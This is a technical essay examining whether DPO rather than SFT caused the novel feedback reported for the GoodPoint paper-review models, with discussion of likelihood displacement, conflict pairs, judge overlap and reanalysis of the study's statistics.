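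Pairs written by people or other models are particularly prone to this problem, since both texts may be unlikely under the model being trained. Rafailov and colleagues' original recipe avoids some of it by drawing both texts from the starting model. Another remedy, from Ren and Sutherland, is to run SFT on both the chosen and the rejected answers before DPO. This makes the model slightly worse at first, but DPO then acts on text that is likely under the model. After four passes of DPO, the resulting model was preferred to one trained the usual way in 69 per cent of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60 per cent of those judged by Claude.

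Two later papers trace the effect to DPO's push on rejected answers. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images as well as text, attributes the problem to "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model already separates from the chosen ones. DPO's weighting should shrink the push on these answers enough to make the pairs harmless, but it often doesn't. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reduces the effect with an optimiser that avoids directions in which the loss curves sharply.

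The choice of rejected feedback therefore matters when training a model to critique papers. Bland comments like those a small model writes by default are good candidates, because making them less likely shifts probability towards rarer criticisms. Rejecting a bizarre factual error that the model would never have made could instead make the bland comments more likely.

### When the chosen text becomes less likely

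The DPO loss depends only on how much training widens the gap in log-probability between the chosen and rejected comments. If training raises the chosen comment's log-probability by 10 and lowers the rejected one's by 10, the gap widens by 20 and, with β at 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13. The loss would be just as low if the chosen comment's log-probability fell by 10 and the rejected one's by 30, although the chosen comment would then be about 22,000 times less likely than before training.

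Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this fall in the chosen text's probability "likelihood displacement". They consider it benign if the text that becomes more probable is about as good as the chosen text, and catastrophic if it is much worse. In their smallest experiment, they asked a model whether it agreed with a statement and trained it on that single prompt to prefer "No" to "Never". For one model, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

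Their analysis explains how training can make the opposite answer more likely. A model represents each word as a list of numbers, and the training step moves along the difference between the chosen word and the rejected one. "No" and "Never" share most of their meaning, so the shared part largely cancels, and what remains may point towards something unrelated or towards "Yes". The more similarly the model represents the two texts, the more probability the chosen text tends to lose. Razin and colleagues tested this with a similarity score based on those representations, and found that its ranking of training samples matched the amount of displacement. The number of edits between the texts did not predict displacement.

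The same thing happened with whole answers. They trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of the models' own answers. For more than 70 per cent of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so the models were mostly trained to prefer one refusal to another. One model's refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent, and the other's fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent.

Corruption pairs resemble this case, since both texts usually make the same criticism. If D is paired with a copy that makes the same point rudely, training that makes the rude copy much less likely may also make the model less likely to produce the discovery that both contain. Geng and colleagues saw a related failure when they trained on answers from a 72-billion-parameter model paired with answers from models with 32 or 14 billion parameters. Both answers in each pair were much better than anything the model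 being trained could write. Training made both less likely, and the model performed worse than it had before training. Human reviewers' comments may also be much better than anything a small model could write, even after someone has spoiled them in one respect.

Displacement can thus lead a model to write feedback that matches no reviewer and is no better than before. According to Ren and Sutherland, the lost probability should go mainly to the text the model was already most likely to produce, which would make its feedback more repetitive. Razin and colleagues find it hard to characterise where the probability goes for long answers. In either case, less agreement with human comments is poor evidence that a model has learned to find new faults.

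### Adding a likelihood term

One common safeguard is to add the SFT loss on the chosen text to the DPO loss:

total loss = DPO loss − λ log π(y⁺ | x)

A model can no longer reduce the total loss by making both texts less likely, because the second term grows as the chosen text becomes less likely. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) shows this effect on school mathematics problems. Plain DPO made the chosen solutions less likely during training, especially when the model had already been fine-tuned on them. With the added term, the chosen solutions became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. SFT alone made both more likely and left the rejected solutions almost as likely as the chosen ones, so a model that learns to imitate good solutions also learns to write similar bad ones.

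Razin and colleagues found that the safeguard prevented the drop in refusals, but that training on only the 5 per cent of pairs whose two texts differed most led to more refusals than the safeguard did.

Mun and colleagues included a likelihood term with λ at 0.2, and *RbtAct*, which trained a model to write single review comments, included one with λ at 0.1. λ alone doesn't determine how much imitation this adds. At the start of training with β at 0.1, DPO multiplies the upward push on the chosen text by 0.05, which is β times the initial weight of 0.5. If λ is 0.2 and the added term sums over all tokens, as in the formula above, its push is four times as strong as DPO's. If the software instead averages over the tokens of a 400-token text, the added push is a hundred times weaker than DPO's. When the term is summed, most of the upward push is ordinary imitation, and that share grows as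 DPO's weight shrinks.

SFT and DPO therefore differ in degree. Most models described as DPO models have first gone through SFT, use the SFT model as their reference, and may keep imitating the chosen texts during DPO through a likelihood term. As in SFT, that term makes the model's output depend on how often a criticism appears in the chosen texts, even while the preference comparisons push the model in a different direction.

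### When the qualities in a pair conflict

In real pairs, the preferred feedback is seldom better in every respect than the rejected feedback. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, make this point about chatbot answers. They asked people to mark the passages they disliked in an answer and had the model rewrite those passages one at a time, so that each pair differed by a single targeted edit. When human judges compared the trained models, training on these edits earned an Elo rating of 1634, compared with 1465 for training on ordinary comparisons of two whole answers and 1377 for SFT on the fully revised answers. These estimates are rough because the judges made only 263 comparisons. Plain DPO on the step-by-step edits sometimes broke down completely, and the best results came from a variant designed for closely contrasting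 pairs. Targeted pairs show the model more clearly what to change, but they make training less stable, as expected from the work on displacement.

Liu and Yan (2026), in *When Scores Conflict with Preferences*, measured how often the preferred answer is worse on some separate criterion. The preferred answer was the longer one in 57 per cent of pairs in HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated chatbot answers, where they wanted short answers. In their pairs of model-written solutions to school mathematics problems, the preferred solution was the incorrect one 71 per cent of the time. They call these conflict pairs, and they show that for small training steps conflict pairs make the model worse on the criterion while the remaining pairs repair it. Before training, a developer can estimate which will win:

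ratio = total improvement across the other pairs / total worsening across the conflict pairs

Below 1, the model should drift in the wrong direction. The ratio correctly indicated whether drift would occur on all six datasets they tried.

In reviewing, the obvious conflict is between acceptance and importance. Suppose a developer has 100 pairs of comments and ranks each pair by whether the authors agreed to act on the comment. In 60 pairs, the accepted comment is less important than the disputed one by an average of one point, and in the other 40 it is more important by one point. The ratio of importance gained to importance lost is 40/60, or 0.67, so DPO should teach the model to raise less important matters. If the accepted comments in those 40 pairs were more important by two points each, the ratio would be 80/60, or 1.33, and DPO should teach the model to raise more important matters,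 even though the accepted comment would still be the less important one in most pairs.

DPO can make a criticism like D, which authors have good reason to dispute, much rarer. If D loses 55 per cent of its comparisons with the other four concerns, its share falls from 10 to 1.5 per cent under the formula for π* at a β of 0.1, whereas filtering the SFT data only halved it in the earlier example. *RbtAct* limits one form of this problem by pairing only comments on the same paper and the same general subject, such as experiments or writing, so an easy request about wording is never paired with a fault in the experiments. However, A and D could still be paired, because both concern the experiments.

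Liu and Yan give conflict pairs less weight, and they calculate that weight from the ratio instead of finding it by trial and error. On the four datasets in their main comparison, this reduced the drift and kept most of what the model had learned from the preferences. To use this method for reviewing, a developer would need an importance score for each criticism from a source other than the authors' replies.

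## What did the experiment behind the claim do and find?

Mun and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba with 8 billion parameters, in two stages and scored it after each. They first fine-tuned it on successful human feedback to produce GoodPoint-SFT, then trained that model further on preference pairs to produce GoodPoint-DPO. The claim therefore compares SFT alone with SFT followed by DPO. The paper appeared in April 2026. The machine-learning conference ICML lists it with a reworded abstract but the same main result, an 83.7 per cent rise in predicted success over Qwen3-8B.

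### From review threads to labelled feedback

The dataset, GoodPoint-ICLR, covers papers submitted to ICLR from 2020 to 2026, together with their reviews and the authors' replies. The paper gives two totals, 19,534 and 18,936 papers, and its abstract rounds to 19,000. The papers from 2020 to 2023 come from *Re2* (2025), a public collection of 19,926 submissions (14,830 with rebuttals) to 24 conferences and 21 workshops. *Re2* contains the initial submissions, which the reviewers read. Revised versions would make poor training material because the authors may already have fixed the faults the reviews describe.

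GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, extracted each criticism, question or suggestion from the discussions as a separate feedback item, leaving out pure praise. It rewrote each item to stand alone, staying close to the reviewer's words. It then matched each item with the authors' reply and labelled the reply for validity (agreed, rebutted or unclear) and for the authors' action (seven labels, ranging from a promise to revise to no response). Human reviewers wrote 5.66 items on average.

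To check how reliable such labels are, two members of the research team labelled 111 items by hand. They agreed on validity for 87 per cent of the items and on the authors' action for 92 per cent. High agreement is to be expected, because authors accept most feedback and two people who nearly always answer "agreed" will seldom differ. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.00 for validity and 0.27 for action. A kappa of zero would result if, for example, one annotator marked all 111 items as agreed and the other marked 97 of them.

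Mun and colleagues prefer a variant of kappa that ignores the imbalance between the labels, which gives 0.75 and 0.84. But the check is little evidence that two people would identify the same rebuttals. This weakness matters more for DPO than for SFT, because DPO uses the rebutted feedback as its rejected examples.

### Training on successes, then on pairs

For SFT, the model passed once through the successful feedback on about 6,000 papers, in batches of 128.

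DPO used two kinds of pair. The real pairs came from about 9,000 papers, and each contained feedback that authors had agreed with and feedback that they had rebutted. If the flood paper's authors accepted D, the criticism of the data split, and rebutted E by pointing to a table of running times, D would be the chosen feedback and E the rejected feedback.

For the corruption pairs, GPT-5 mini, a smaller OpenAI model, received a paper's title and abstract and one item. It rewrote the item in five ways, each meant to damage a single quality. The table shows the five instructions applied to concern D, with invented wording.

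| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | The random split puts days of the same flood into both training and test data, so the reported accuracy is probably too high. Could you split by flood and report it again? |
| Generic | The evaluation may overstate performance. Could you revise the protocol and report the results again? |
| Vague | There may be a problem with how the flood data are split. |
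| Inaccurate | The test data contain only dry days, so the reported accuracy says nothing about floods. Could you add some floods and report it again? |
| Non-essential | The diagram of the data split would be easier to read in other colours. |
| Unsupportive | The split is useless because the same floods are on both sides. Redo it by flood. |

The method follows an earlier project by some of the same researchers. *Aligning LLMs to Ask Good Questions* (Li, Mun and colleagues, 2025) trained models to ask patients better follow-up questions. The researchers divided question quality into six attributes, such as clarity and diagnostic relevance. A language model then wrote a better and a worse version of each real question, changing one attribute at a time, and an LLM judge discarded pairs that did not differ as intended. When a 3-billion-parameter model asked the questions in a simulated consultation,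 73.5 per cent of diagnoses were correct before training, 79.0 per cent after SFT on human-written questions and 87.8 per cent after DPO on the pairs. DPO on pairs that were written to differ in general quality, rather than in separate attributes, gave 83.8 per cent.

GoodPoint uses only the worsened versions. Mun and colleagues checked them with an LLM judge, which received the original and the five rewrites in random order. The judge predicted which quality each rewrite had damaged, then scored from 1 to 3 how clear the damage was and how well the rewrite preserved the other qualities.

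| Corruption | Judge identified the damaged quality | Clarity of the damage | Survival of other qualities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 62.5% | 1.83 | 2.92 |
| Vague | 94.5% | 1.86 | 2.98 |
| Inaccurate | 99.2% | 2.98 | 2.48 |
| Non-essential | 96.9% | 3.00 | 2.56 |
| Unsupportive | 98.2% | 2.68 | 2.88 |

The researchers removed rewrites that the judge had misidentified or scored below 2, which must have included more than a third of the generic rewrites and many of the vague ones. Those are the two groups that teach a model to be specific, which is how the pairs in the earlier flood example made rare criticisms more common. The remaining pairs therefore probably focus more on accuracy, importance and tone.

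They set β to 0.1 and the coefficient of the likelihood term to 0.2, the same values Meta used for its Llama 3 models (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). Meta's researchers added the term partly to preserve the format of the answers. Mun and colleagues stopped DPO at step 50 to prevent overfitting. The run was therefore short, covering about 6,400 pairs in batches of 128.

They also removed duplicates from the DPO data. When items from several reviewers had text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) with a similarity above 0.5, they kept one at random. For the flood paper, this might reduce the five requests for more datasets to one, making A no more common than D. Each SFT target was one reviewer's list, so a request that every reviewer made still appeared in every list.

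### How the study scored feedback

The test set has about 1,200 papers, including some from ICLR 2026 that the researchers held out in case the models had already seen older papers and their reviews. The main score depends on the predictor of author replies and a quality filter.

The researchers trained the predictor on 3,000 papers, balancing accepted and rebutted items because rebuttals are scarce. On a test set of 1,000 human comments, it was right about validity 71.7 per cent of the time and about the authors' action 65.0 per cent of the time. A predictor that called every comment valid would have scored 86.4 per cent on validity, the share of comments that authors had accepted, but could not have distinguished valid comments from invalid ones. The reported precision of 0.815 and F1 of 0.754 are consistent with a predictor that recognised about half of the invalid comments and wrongly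 rejected about a quarter of the valid ones.

The predictor may also be too lenient towards bland feedback. It forecast rather high acceptance for both Qwen3-8B and GoodPoint-DPO, and Mun and colleagues suspect that it was accepting generic items it should have refused. They added the quality filter partly for this reason. GPT-5 mini scores each item from 1 to 5 on five qualities, and the filter compares the scores with the averages for human feedback:

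| Quality | Average score of human feedback | Corruption that damages it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.37 | Inaccurate |
| Prioritisation | 4.44 | Non-essential |
| Constructive tone | 4.62 | Unsupportive |
| Grounding in the paper | 4.36 | Generic |
| Actionability | 3.49 | Vague |

This standard is demanding because a score of 4 is below the human average on every quality except actionability. The qualities also correspond closely to the five corruptions, and the model that wrote the corruptions also does the scoring. DPO, unlike SFT, therefore trained on much the same distinctions that the filter later measured.

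The researchers measured agreement with the consensus separately. They first discarded pairs of items whose embeddings were too dissimilar to be likely matches, with a cut-off of 0.55 for two human items and 0.45 for a human item and a model's. They then used GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, to judge whether the items in each remaining pair matched, given the paper's abstract. They compared the reviewers' items with one another to find the consensus set, then compared that set with the feedback from the model being tested.

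Three annotators had labelled a sample of pairs from 40 papers. Compared with their labels, GPT-5.2 found 78 per cent of the matches between human items and almost never reported a false one. Because it missed some matches, the consensus set is too small, and some feedback that repeats a point two reviewers made counts as novel.

The reported recall for matches between human and model items is 0.89, an average over three similarity bands weighted by the number of pairs in each. Three quarters of the pairs fall into the lowest band, where the sample contained only two matches and GPT-5.2 found both. In the middle band, it found four of eight. Weighting the bands by their expected number of matches instead gives a recall of about 0.75, so perhaps a quarter of the model items that match the consensus are recorded as non-matches. This estimate is rough because the retained sample has only 23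 matching pairs.

The models also wrote lists of very different lengths, so Mun and colleagues sampled five items per paper to keep longer lists from having an advantage.

### Success and agreement with reviewers

DPO produced the larger gain in predicted success, and SFT produced the larger gain in consensus precision.

| Model | Items per paper | Predicted success | Consensus precision |
|---|---|---|---|
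| Qwen3-8B (starting model) | 20.85 | 8.0% | 0.069 |
| GoodPoint-SFT | 4.15 | 9.2% | 0.138 |
| GoodPoint-DPO | 5.71 | 14.7% | 0.093 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.72 | 45.8% | 0.130 |

SFT doubled precision, the share of items that matched the consensus, putting an 8-billion-parameter model slightly ahead of GPT-5.2 on that measure. But it raised predicted success by only 15 per cent. DPO then raised predicted success by a further 60 per cent but lost about two thirds of the gain in precision. GPT-5.2 had no special training for the task, yet its predicted success was three times that of the better GoodPoint model.

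These are rates per item, and the model wrote far fewer items after either stage than before training. If the rates held for the complete lists, the starting model would produce about 1.7 successful items per paper, compared with 0.4 for GoodPoint-SFT, 0.8 for GoodPoint-DPO and 9.5 for GPT-5.2. An author who can skim twenty comments might get more from the starting model, while one who reads only a few would do better with GoodPoint-DPO. Mun and colleagues note that the shorter lists are closer to human reviews but could cover less.

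Training made the feedback less bland. On average, the starting model scored well below human comments for grounding and prioritisation, and lower even than 1,000 human comments that authors had rejected. GoodPoint-DPO improved by 0.75 points on grounding, and GoodPoint-SFT by 0.7 on prioritisation.

Each model's agreement with the consensus looks different when the older papers are separated from those submitted to ICLR 2026. The first two columns of scores cover 424 papers and the last three cover 519. Gemini-3-flash is a Google model.

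| Model | Precision, 2020–2025 | Recall, 2020–2025 | Precision, 2026 | Recall, 2026 | F1, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| GoodPoint-SFT | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| GoodPoint-DPO | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Gemini-3-flash | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |

On the older papers, GoodPoint-DPO matched the consensus slightly less well than the model before any training (0.004 lower in precision and 0.019 lower in recall), so its overall advantage comes entirely from the 2026 papers. Mun and colleagues write that both trained models beat every open model of similar size in both periods, but their own results show that this is wrong for GoodPoint-DPO. They also suggest that DPO may generalise better, since GoodPoint-DPO had higher recall than GoodPoint-SFT in 2026 (0.126 against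 0.118) and its F1 was only slightly lower (0.102 against 0.113).

Those last differences may well be due to chance. The paper reports margins of error below 0.001 for every metric, based on 1,000 random resamplings, but these look too small. GoodPoint-SFT wrote roughly 3,900 items on these 943 papers, and even if every item were independent, the margin on its precision would be about 0.01. The overall precision gap between the two trained models, 0.045, is much larger and probably real. Their overall recall is nearly the same, at about 0.11 when the two periods are weighted by their number of papers, compared with between 0.08 and 0.09 for the starting model. SFT therefore leads in matching reviewers mostly because it wrote fewer items that the reviewers did not agree on.

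### Aligned and novel feedback

To compare aligned with novel feedback, Mun and colleagues calculated each trained model's relative gain over Qwen3-8B:

relative gain = (trained model's rate − starting model's rate) / starting model's rate

A gain of 0.93 means that the rate nearly doubled.

| Model | Gain in aligned feedback | Gain in novel feedback |
|---|---|---|
| GoodPoint-SFT | 0.64 | 0.24 |
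| GoodPoint-DPO | 0.93 | 0.88 |

GoodPoint-DPO gained more than GoodPoint-SFT on both aligned and novel feedback. Aligned feedback grew much more than novel feedback after SFT, but only slightly more after DPO. The paper also cites SFT's higher score for matching the consensus as evidence that SFT drives alignment.

GoodPoint-SFT matched the consensus more often, but GoodPoint-DPO had the larger gain in aligned feedback, because a match counts as aligned only if it is also predicted to succeed. SFT doubled the rate of matches but raised the rate of aligned items by only 64 per cent, so a smaller share of its matches passed the success test than before training. DPO raised the rate of matches by about 35 per cent and the rate of aligned items by 93 per cent, so a larger share passed. GoodPoint-SFT seems to have made the reviewers' points more often, while GoodPoint-DPO seems to have put them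 in a form that the predictor and the filter accepted.

The relative gains also don't show how much feedback of each sort there was. If matching the consensus and being predicted to succeed were unrelated in the starting model, about 0.55 points of its 8.0 per cent of successful items would be aligned and 7.45 novel. SFT, the method that "drives alignment", would then have added 0.35 points of aligned feedback and 1.8 points of novel feedback. It would have added more aligned feedback than novel only if more than about 2.2 of the 8.0 points had been aligned at the start.

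These gains are not fully consistent with the success rates in the earlier table. A model's success rate is the sum of its aligned and novel rates, so its relative gain should lie between theirs. GoodPoint-SFT's success rate rose by 15 per cent, less than the gain in either component (24 and 64 per cent). GoodPoint-DPO's rose by 84 per cent, just below its component gains of 88 and 93 per cent. The two analyses probably cover different papers. A success rate can be calculated for every test paper, but feedback can match the consensus only where reviewers agreed on something, which would explain why the consensus evaluation includes 943 papers instead of about 1,200.

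### Which subjects gained

Mun and colleagues attribute the difference to the broader dimensions of quality that DPO optimises. To support this further, they used GPT-4.1 mini to sort the feedback by subject, and an item could belong to several subjects.

| Subject | Novel, SFT | Novel, DPO | Aligned, SFT | Aligned, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More datasets | 0.88 | 1.73 | 0.04 | 0.56 |
| Ablation experiments | 0.06 | 1.08 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
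| Efficiency of the algorithm | −0.30 | 0.08 | −0.10 | 0.05 |
| Theoretical soundness | −0.37 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Implications of the research | 0.45 | 2.48 | 0.81 | 1.98 |
| Ethics | 1.58 | 1.49 | – | – |
| Missing citations | 11.50 | 6.85 | – | – |
| Novelty of the paper | −0.55 | −1.00 | −0.18 | −1.00 |
| Clarity and presentation | 0.31 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| Comparison with earlier work | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.23 | 1.19 |
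| Reproducibility | −0.20 | 0.39 | 0.93 | 2.66 |

A dash means the starting model had no such feedback, so the relative gain is undefined. Ablation experiments remove one part of a method at a time to measure how much each part contributes.

According to the paper, GoodPoint-SFT's gains in novel feedback came mostly from requests for more datasets, while GoodPoint-DPO also gained in ablations, efficiency and theory. The researchers take this as a sign that DPO promotes "a more generalized capacity for novel feedback generation". The table does show broader gains after DPO, with novel feedback increasing on ten of the eleven subjects, compared with seven after SFT. Missing citations had the largest gain in novel feedback after both SFT and DPO, but a gain of 11.50 suggests that the starting model hardly ever mentioned them, so a few extra comments could explain the increase.

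Requests for more datasets complicate this reading, because they grew about twice as much after DPO as after SFT. Such a request is perhaps the most predictable comment a reviewer can make, yet it counts as novel on any paper whose reviewers didn't make it.

The gains in efficiency and theory after DPO are also small next to the overall gain in novel feedback of 0.88. Because theory grew more slowly than the total, its share of GoodPoint-DPO's novel items was roughly 39 per cent lower than in the starting model's, while the share about more datasets was about 45 per cent higher. SFT shifted both shares in the same direction, with theory down 49 per cent and datasets up 52 per cent. The two trained models differ most clearly in ablations, whose share of novel feedback rose by about 11 per cent after DPO and fell by about 15 per cent after SFT.

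### The study with paper authors

To test whether authors would value the feedback, Mun and colleagues recruited 13 researchers to each rate comments on a paper of their own. Most of the papers had been submitted to natural language processing conferences. Each researcher saw five randomly chosen comments from each of three models, one at a time and in shuffled order. GoodPoint-SFT was not among the three models, so the ratings can't be used to compare SFT with DPO.

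For every item, the authors said whether they agreed the point was valid and what they would do about it. They also rated how specific and how helpful it was on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Measure | Qwen3-8B | GoodPoint-DPO | Gemini-3-flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items rated | 65 | 62 | 65 |
| Valid | 41.5% | 58.1% | 72.3% |
| Actionable | 32.3% | 40.3% | 56.9% |
| Specificity | 2.89 | 3.50 | 4.42 |
| Helpfulness | 2.25 | 2.77 | 3.40 |

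GoodPoint-DPO scored higher than its starting model on all four measures, but only the differences in specificity and helpfulness were statistically significant. Gemini-3-flash was significantly better than Qwen3-8B on all four. The paper also reports that it was significantly better than GoodPoint-DPO on everything except actionability, but the significance of the validity result is doubtful. The authors who rated the feedback accepted 47 of Gemini's 65 items and 36 of GoodPoint-DPO's 62, and a simple test suggests that a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The tests also treat the items as independent, although the same 13 people rated all of them.

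The improvement was smaller in authors' ratings than on the automatic score. Authors were 25 per cent more likely to be willing to act on an item from GoodPoint-DPO than on one from Qwen3-8B, whereas predicted success rose by 84 per cent. The two measures differ because the automatic one also applies the quality filter, and with so few ratings the true figure could be much higher or lower than 25 per cent. It is still the study's only estimate based on people judging feedback on their own work.

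Judging by the authors' answers, the models also often asked for things the paper already contained. In replies to human reviewers, authors accepted a point but referred to an existing passage in 2.1 per cent of cases, and rejected a point by referring to one in 1.3 per cent. For the models, the ranges were 3.1 to 8.1 per cent and 4.6 to 24.2 per cent. Mun and colleagues suspect that the models struggle with long papers. One participant complained that a comment from Qwen3-8B was too vague to judge, and another thought that one from Gemini-3-flash read like a hallucination.

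## Does the experiment show that DPO itself caused the novelty?

To show that DPO caused the novelty, the experiment would need to compare two models that differ only in their training objective. GoodPoint-SFT and GoodPoint-DPO also differ in their starting point, the papers they were trained on and the lists of comments they learned from. The model that judged their feedback had also written some of the training data. Some of these doubts have good answers, and one recalculation makes part of the claim look stronger than the paper's own comparison does.

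### What the DPO stage added

The published gains compare both trained models with Qwen3-8B, so GoodPoint-DPO's gain includes whatever SFT had already achieved. This may be why its gain is larger even on aligned feedback, at 0.93 against 0.64 for GoodPoint-SFT. Dividing GoodPoint-DPO's rate by GoodPoint-SFT's isolates the DPO stage, giving 1.93/1.64, or 1.18, for aligned feedback and 1.88/1.24, or 1.52, for novel feedback.

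| Change in the rate | SFT stage | DPO stage |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned feedback | +64% | +18% |
| Novel feedback | +24% | +52% |

"DPO drives novelty, while SFT drives alignment" fits these figures well as a description of the two stages. But the finished model, GoodPoint-DPO, has nearly the same mix of aligned and novel feedback as the untrained model, with more successful feedback of both kinds. The ratio of aligned to novel feedback rose by 32 per cent after SFT, then fell back to 3 per cent above its starting value after DPO.

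The novel rate can rise because more items fall outside the consensus or more of those items pass the success test. The precision scores give a rough estimate of each effect. The share of items outside the consensus was 93.1 per cent for Qwen3-8B, 86.2 per cent for GoodPoint-SFT and 90.7 per cent for GoodPoint-DPO. From GoodPoint-SFT to GoodPoint-DPO, the share rose by only 5 per cent in relative terms, so the items outside the consensus must have become about 44 per cent more likely to pass. Items that matched the consensus also became more likely to pass, by roughly 75 per cent.

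So most of GoodPoint-DPO's gain in novelty comes from its points succeeding more often. It made points outside the consensus slightly less often than Qwen3-8B did. It may just have stated the same concerns in more detail.

The aligned figures are also based on few items. If the analysis used the five sampled items per paper, and matching and success were unrelated in the starting model, the 943 papers would have about 26 aligned items from Qwen3-8B, 35 from GoodPoint-SFT and 50 from GoodPoint-DPO. The difference between the two trained models could easily be due to chance, especially as GoodPoint-SFT wrote fewer items. GoodPoint-SFT would have about 360 novel items and GoodPoint-DPO about 660, a difference far too large to be sampling error. SFT's lead on raw matching, which counts matched items whether or not they were successful, is also based on hundreds of items.

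### Totals that do not add up

As noted earlier, the total success rates don't fit the gains in aligned and novel feedback. The DPO stage alone has the same problem, because it raised total success by 60 per cent, more than it raised either aligned or novel feedback.

The most likely reason is still that the success rate covers all of the roughly 1,200 test papers and the consensus analysis only 943, although this is an inference. If Qwen3-8B succeeded 8.0 per cent of the time on both the 943 papers and the rest, GoodPoint-SFT must have succeeded at least 9.9 per cent of the time on the 943. Its overall rate was 9.2 per cent, so it would have succeeded at most 6.6 per cent of the time on the rest. SFT would then have raised the success rate on papers where reviewers agreed and lowered it where they did not.

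That would be an interesting result and would fit the idea that imitation favours common criticisms. But a difference in how the researchers sampled or filtered items could produce the same mismatch. The figures of 18 and 52 per cent are only approximate until someone recalculates all the rates on one set of items.

### A judge close to the training data

Most of the extra novelty is extra success, so the result depends heavily on the success test. The judge in that test, GPT-5 mini, is the same model that wrote the corruption pairs used as training data. *Preference Leakage* (2025) describes a similar problem, in which a judge gives scores that are too high because it is related to the model that generated the training data.

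GPT-5 mini wrote only the rejected texts in GoodPoint's corruption pairs, so the trained model learned to avoid its writing. The usual concern, that a judge rewards a style the model copied from the generator, therefore doesn't apply in the same way. But the model could still have learned GPT-5 mini's criteria for what makes a comment generic or vague. If those criteria differ from an author's, DPO may have taught the model to score well with the judge on points that authors care little about.

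The pass mark can also make a modest improvement look large. Suppose a model's grounding scores average one point below the pass mark, with a standard deviation of one point. About 16 per cent of its items would pass. If every score rose by 0.75 points, GoodPoint-DPO's average gain on grounding, 40 per cent would pass. Better grounding alone could therefore more than double the success rate, even if the model's feedback identified no new faults.

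Novel items are also harder to verify than aligned ones. An aligned item matches a criticism that the paper's authors accepted from at least two reviewers, which is independent evidence that they would accept it again. The only evidence for a novel item comes from a predictor that was trained on replies to human comments and may accept generic items, and from a judge that is given only an excerpt of the paper. If the model wrongly criticises the flood paper for omitting its running times, and the table of times is outside the excerpt, GPT-5 mini is unlikely to catch the mistake.

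Two results count against these doubts. GPT-5.2 had the highest predicted success in the earlier comparison without training on any corruption pairs, so the score measures more than exposure to them (although GPT-5.2 and the judge come from the same company). Authors who rated comments on their own papers also found GoodPoint-DPO more specific and more helpful than Qwen3-8B, and GPT-5 mini had no part in those ratings, so at least some of the improvement is real. The ratings don't show how much of the improvement came from DPO, or whether the improvement was larger outside the consensus.

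### The objective or the data?

The DPO data came from more papers than the SFT data, but Mun and colleagues stopped DPO so early that the model saw pairs from at most 6,400 papers, about as many as SFT used. The DPO model was still trained for longer in total, because it had already been through SFT.

The lists of comments are a more serious problem, because the reviewers' comments were merged and stripped of duplicates only in the DPO data. On the flood paper, merging raises the combined share of C, D and E, the concerns outside the consensus, from 30 to 60 per cent. A model that learned to imitate merged lists would therefore double its share of such concerns without any preference training. Merged lists are also longer, which may be why GoodPoint-DPO wrote 5.71 items per paper and GoodPoint-SFT only 4.15. If a model tends to list common concerns first, a longer list will include more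 of the others.

One reply is that DPO doesn't imitate its chosen texts in this way. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* derives the result of ideal training when the chosen and rejected texts are independent draws:

final probability ∝ starting probability × (share among chosen / share among rejected)^(1/β)

If concern A makes up 20 per cent of both the chosen and the rejected comments, the ratio is 1 and the probability of A doesn't change, however rare or common A is. So merging would have no effect if it changed both sides equally.

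DPO itself may not have caused the novelty. Authors rebut few comments, so a paper will seldom have two rebuttals of the same criticism to merge. Suppose that, over many papers like the flood one, the rejected comments keep the reviewers' original shares while merging gives each concern 20 per cent of the chosen comments. The ratio of chosen share to rejected share is then 0.4 for A and 2 for D. With β at 0.1, ideal training would multiply A's probability by about 0.0001 and D's by about 1,000, before rescaling. A run of 50 steps would make only a small part of that change, but in the same direction. The DPO objective would then produce novelty only because of how the researchers removed duplicates.

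The likelihood term also trains the model, to some extent, to imitate the chosen lists directly. In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) plotted the combined loss for a single pair of texts. With a coefficient of 0.1, it behaved much like plain DPO. At 1 it raised the chosen text's probability as intended, and at 10 it pulled the model far from the reference model. GoodPoint's coefficient of 0.2 is close to the 0.1 case.

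After DPO, the model no longer made successful comments about the paper's novelty. This is another hint that the data mattered, because nothing in the objective singles out that subject. Authors presumably rebut the criticism that their work isn't new more often than most other criticisms. If so, the model would have learned from the real pairs to avoid it.

### Evidence from experiments with better controls

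The best evidence that preference training adds something beyond the data comes from the earlier project on medical questions. Li and colleagues ran the comparison that GoodPoint lacks. They also used SFT to train a model on the human questions and the improved versions from their synthetic pairs. The table compares that model with one trained by DPO on all the pairs mixed together. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred a model's questions to the untrained model's.

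| Model size and training | Win rate | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, SFT | 62.5% | 83.8% |
| 3 billion parameters, DPO | 68.6% | 85.0% |
| 8 billion parameters, SFT | 54.7% | 85.8% |
| 8 billion parameters, DPO | 68.2% | 88.7% |

DPO did better in every comparison, but the test had only 302 diagnostic cases, so DPO's lead in diagnosis was about four cases for the smaller model and nine for the larger one. (The smaller model's 87.8 per cent, reported earlier, came from averaging the weights of models that Li and colleagues had trained separately on each attribute.) The win rates favour DPO more clearly. Pairs of an original question and a corrupted copy also helped on their own, which supports GoodPoint's use of them, although adding improved versions worked best.

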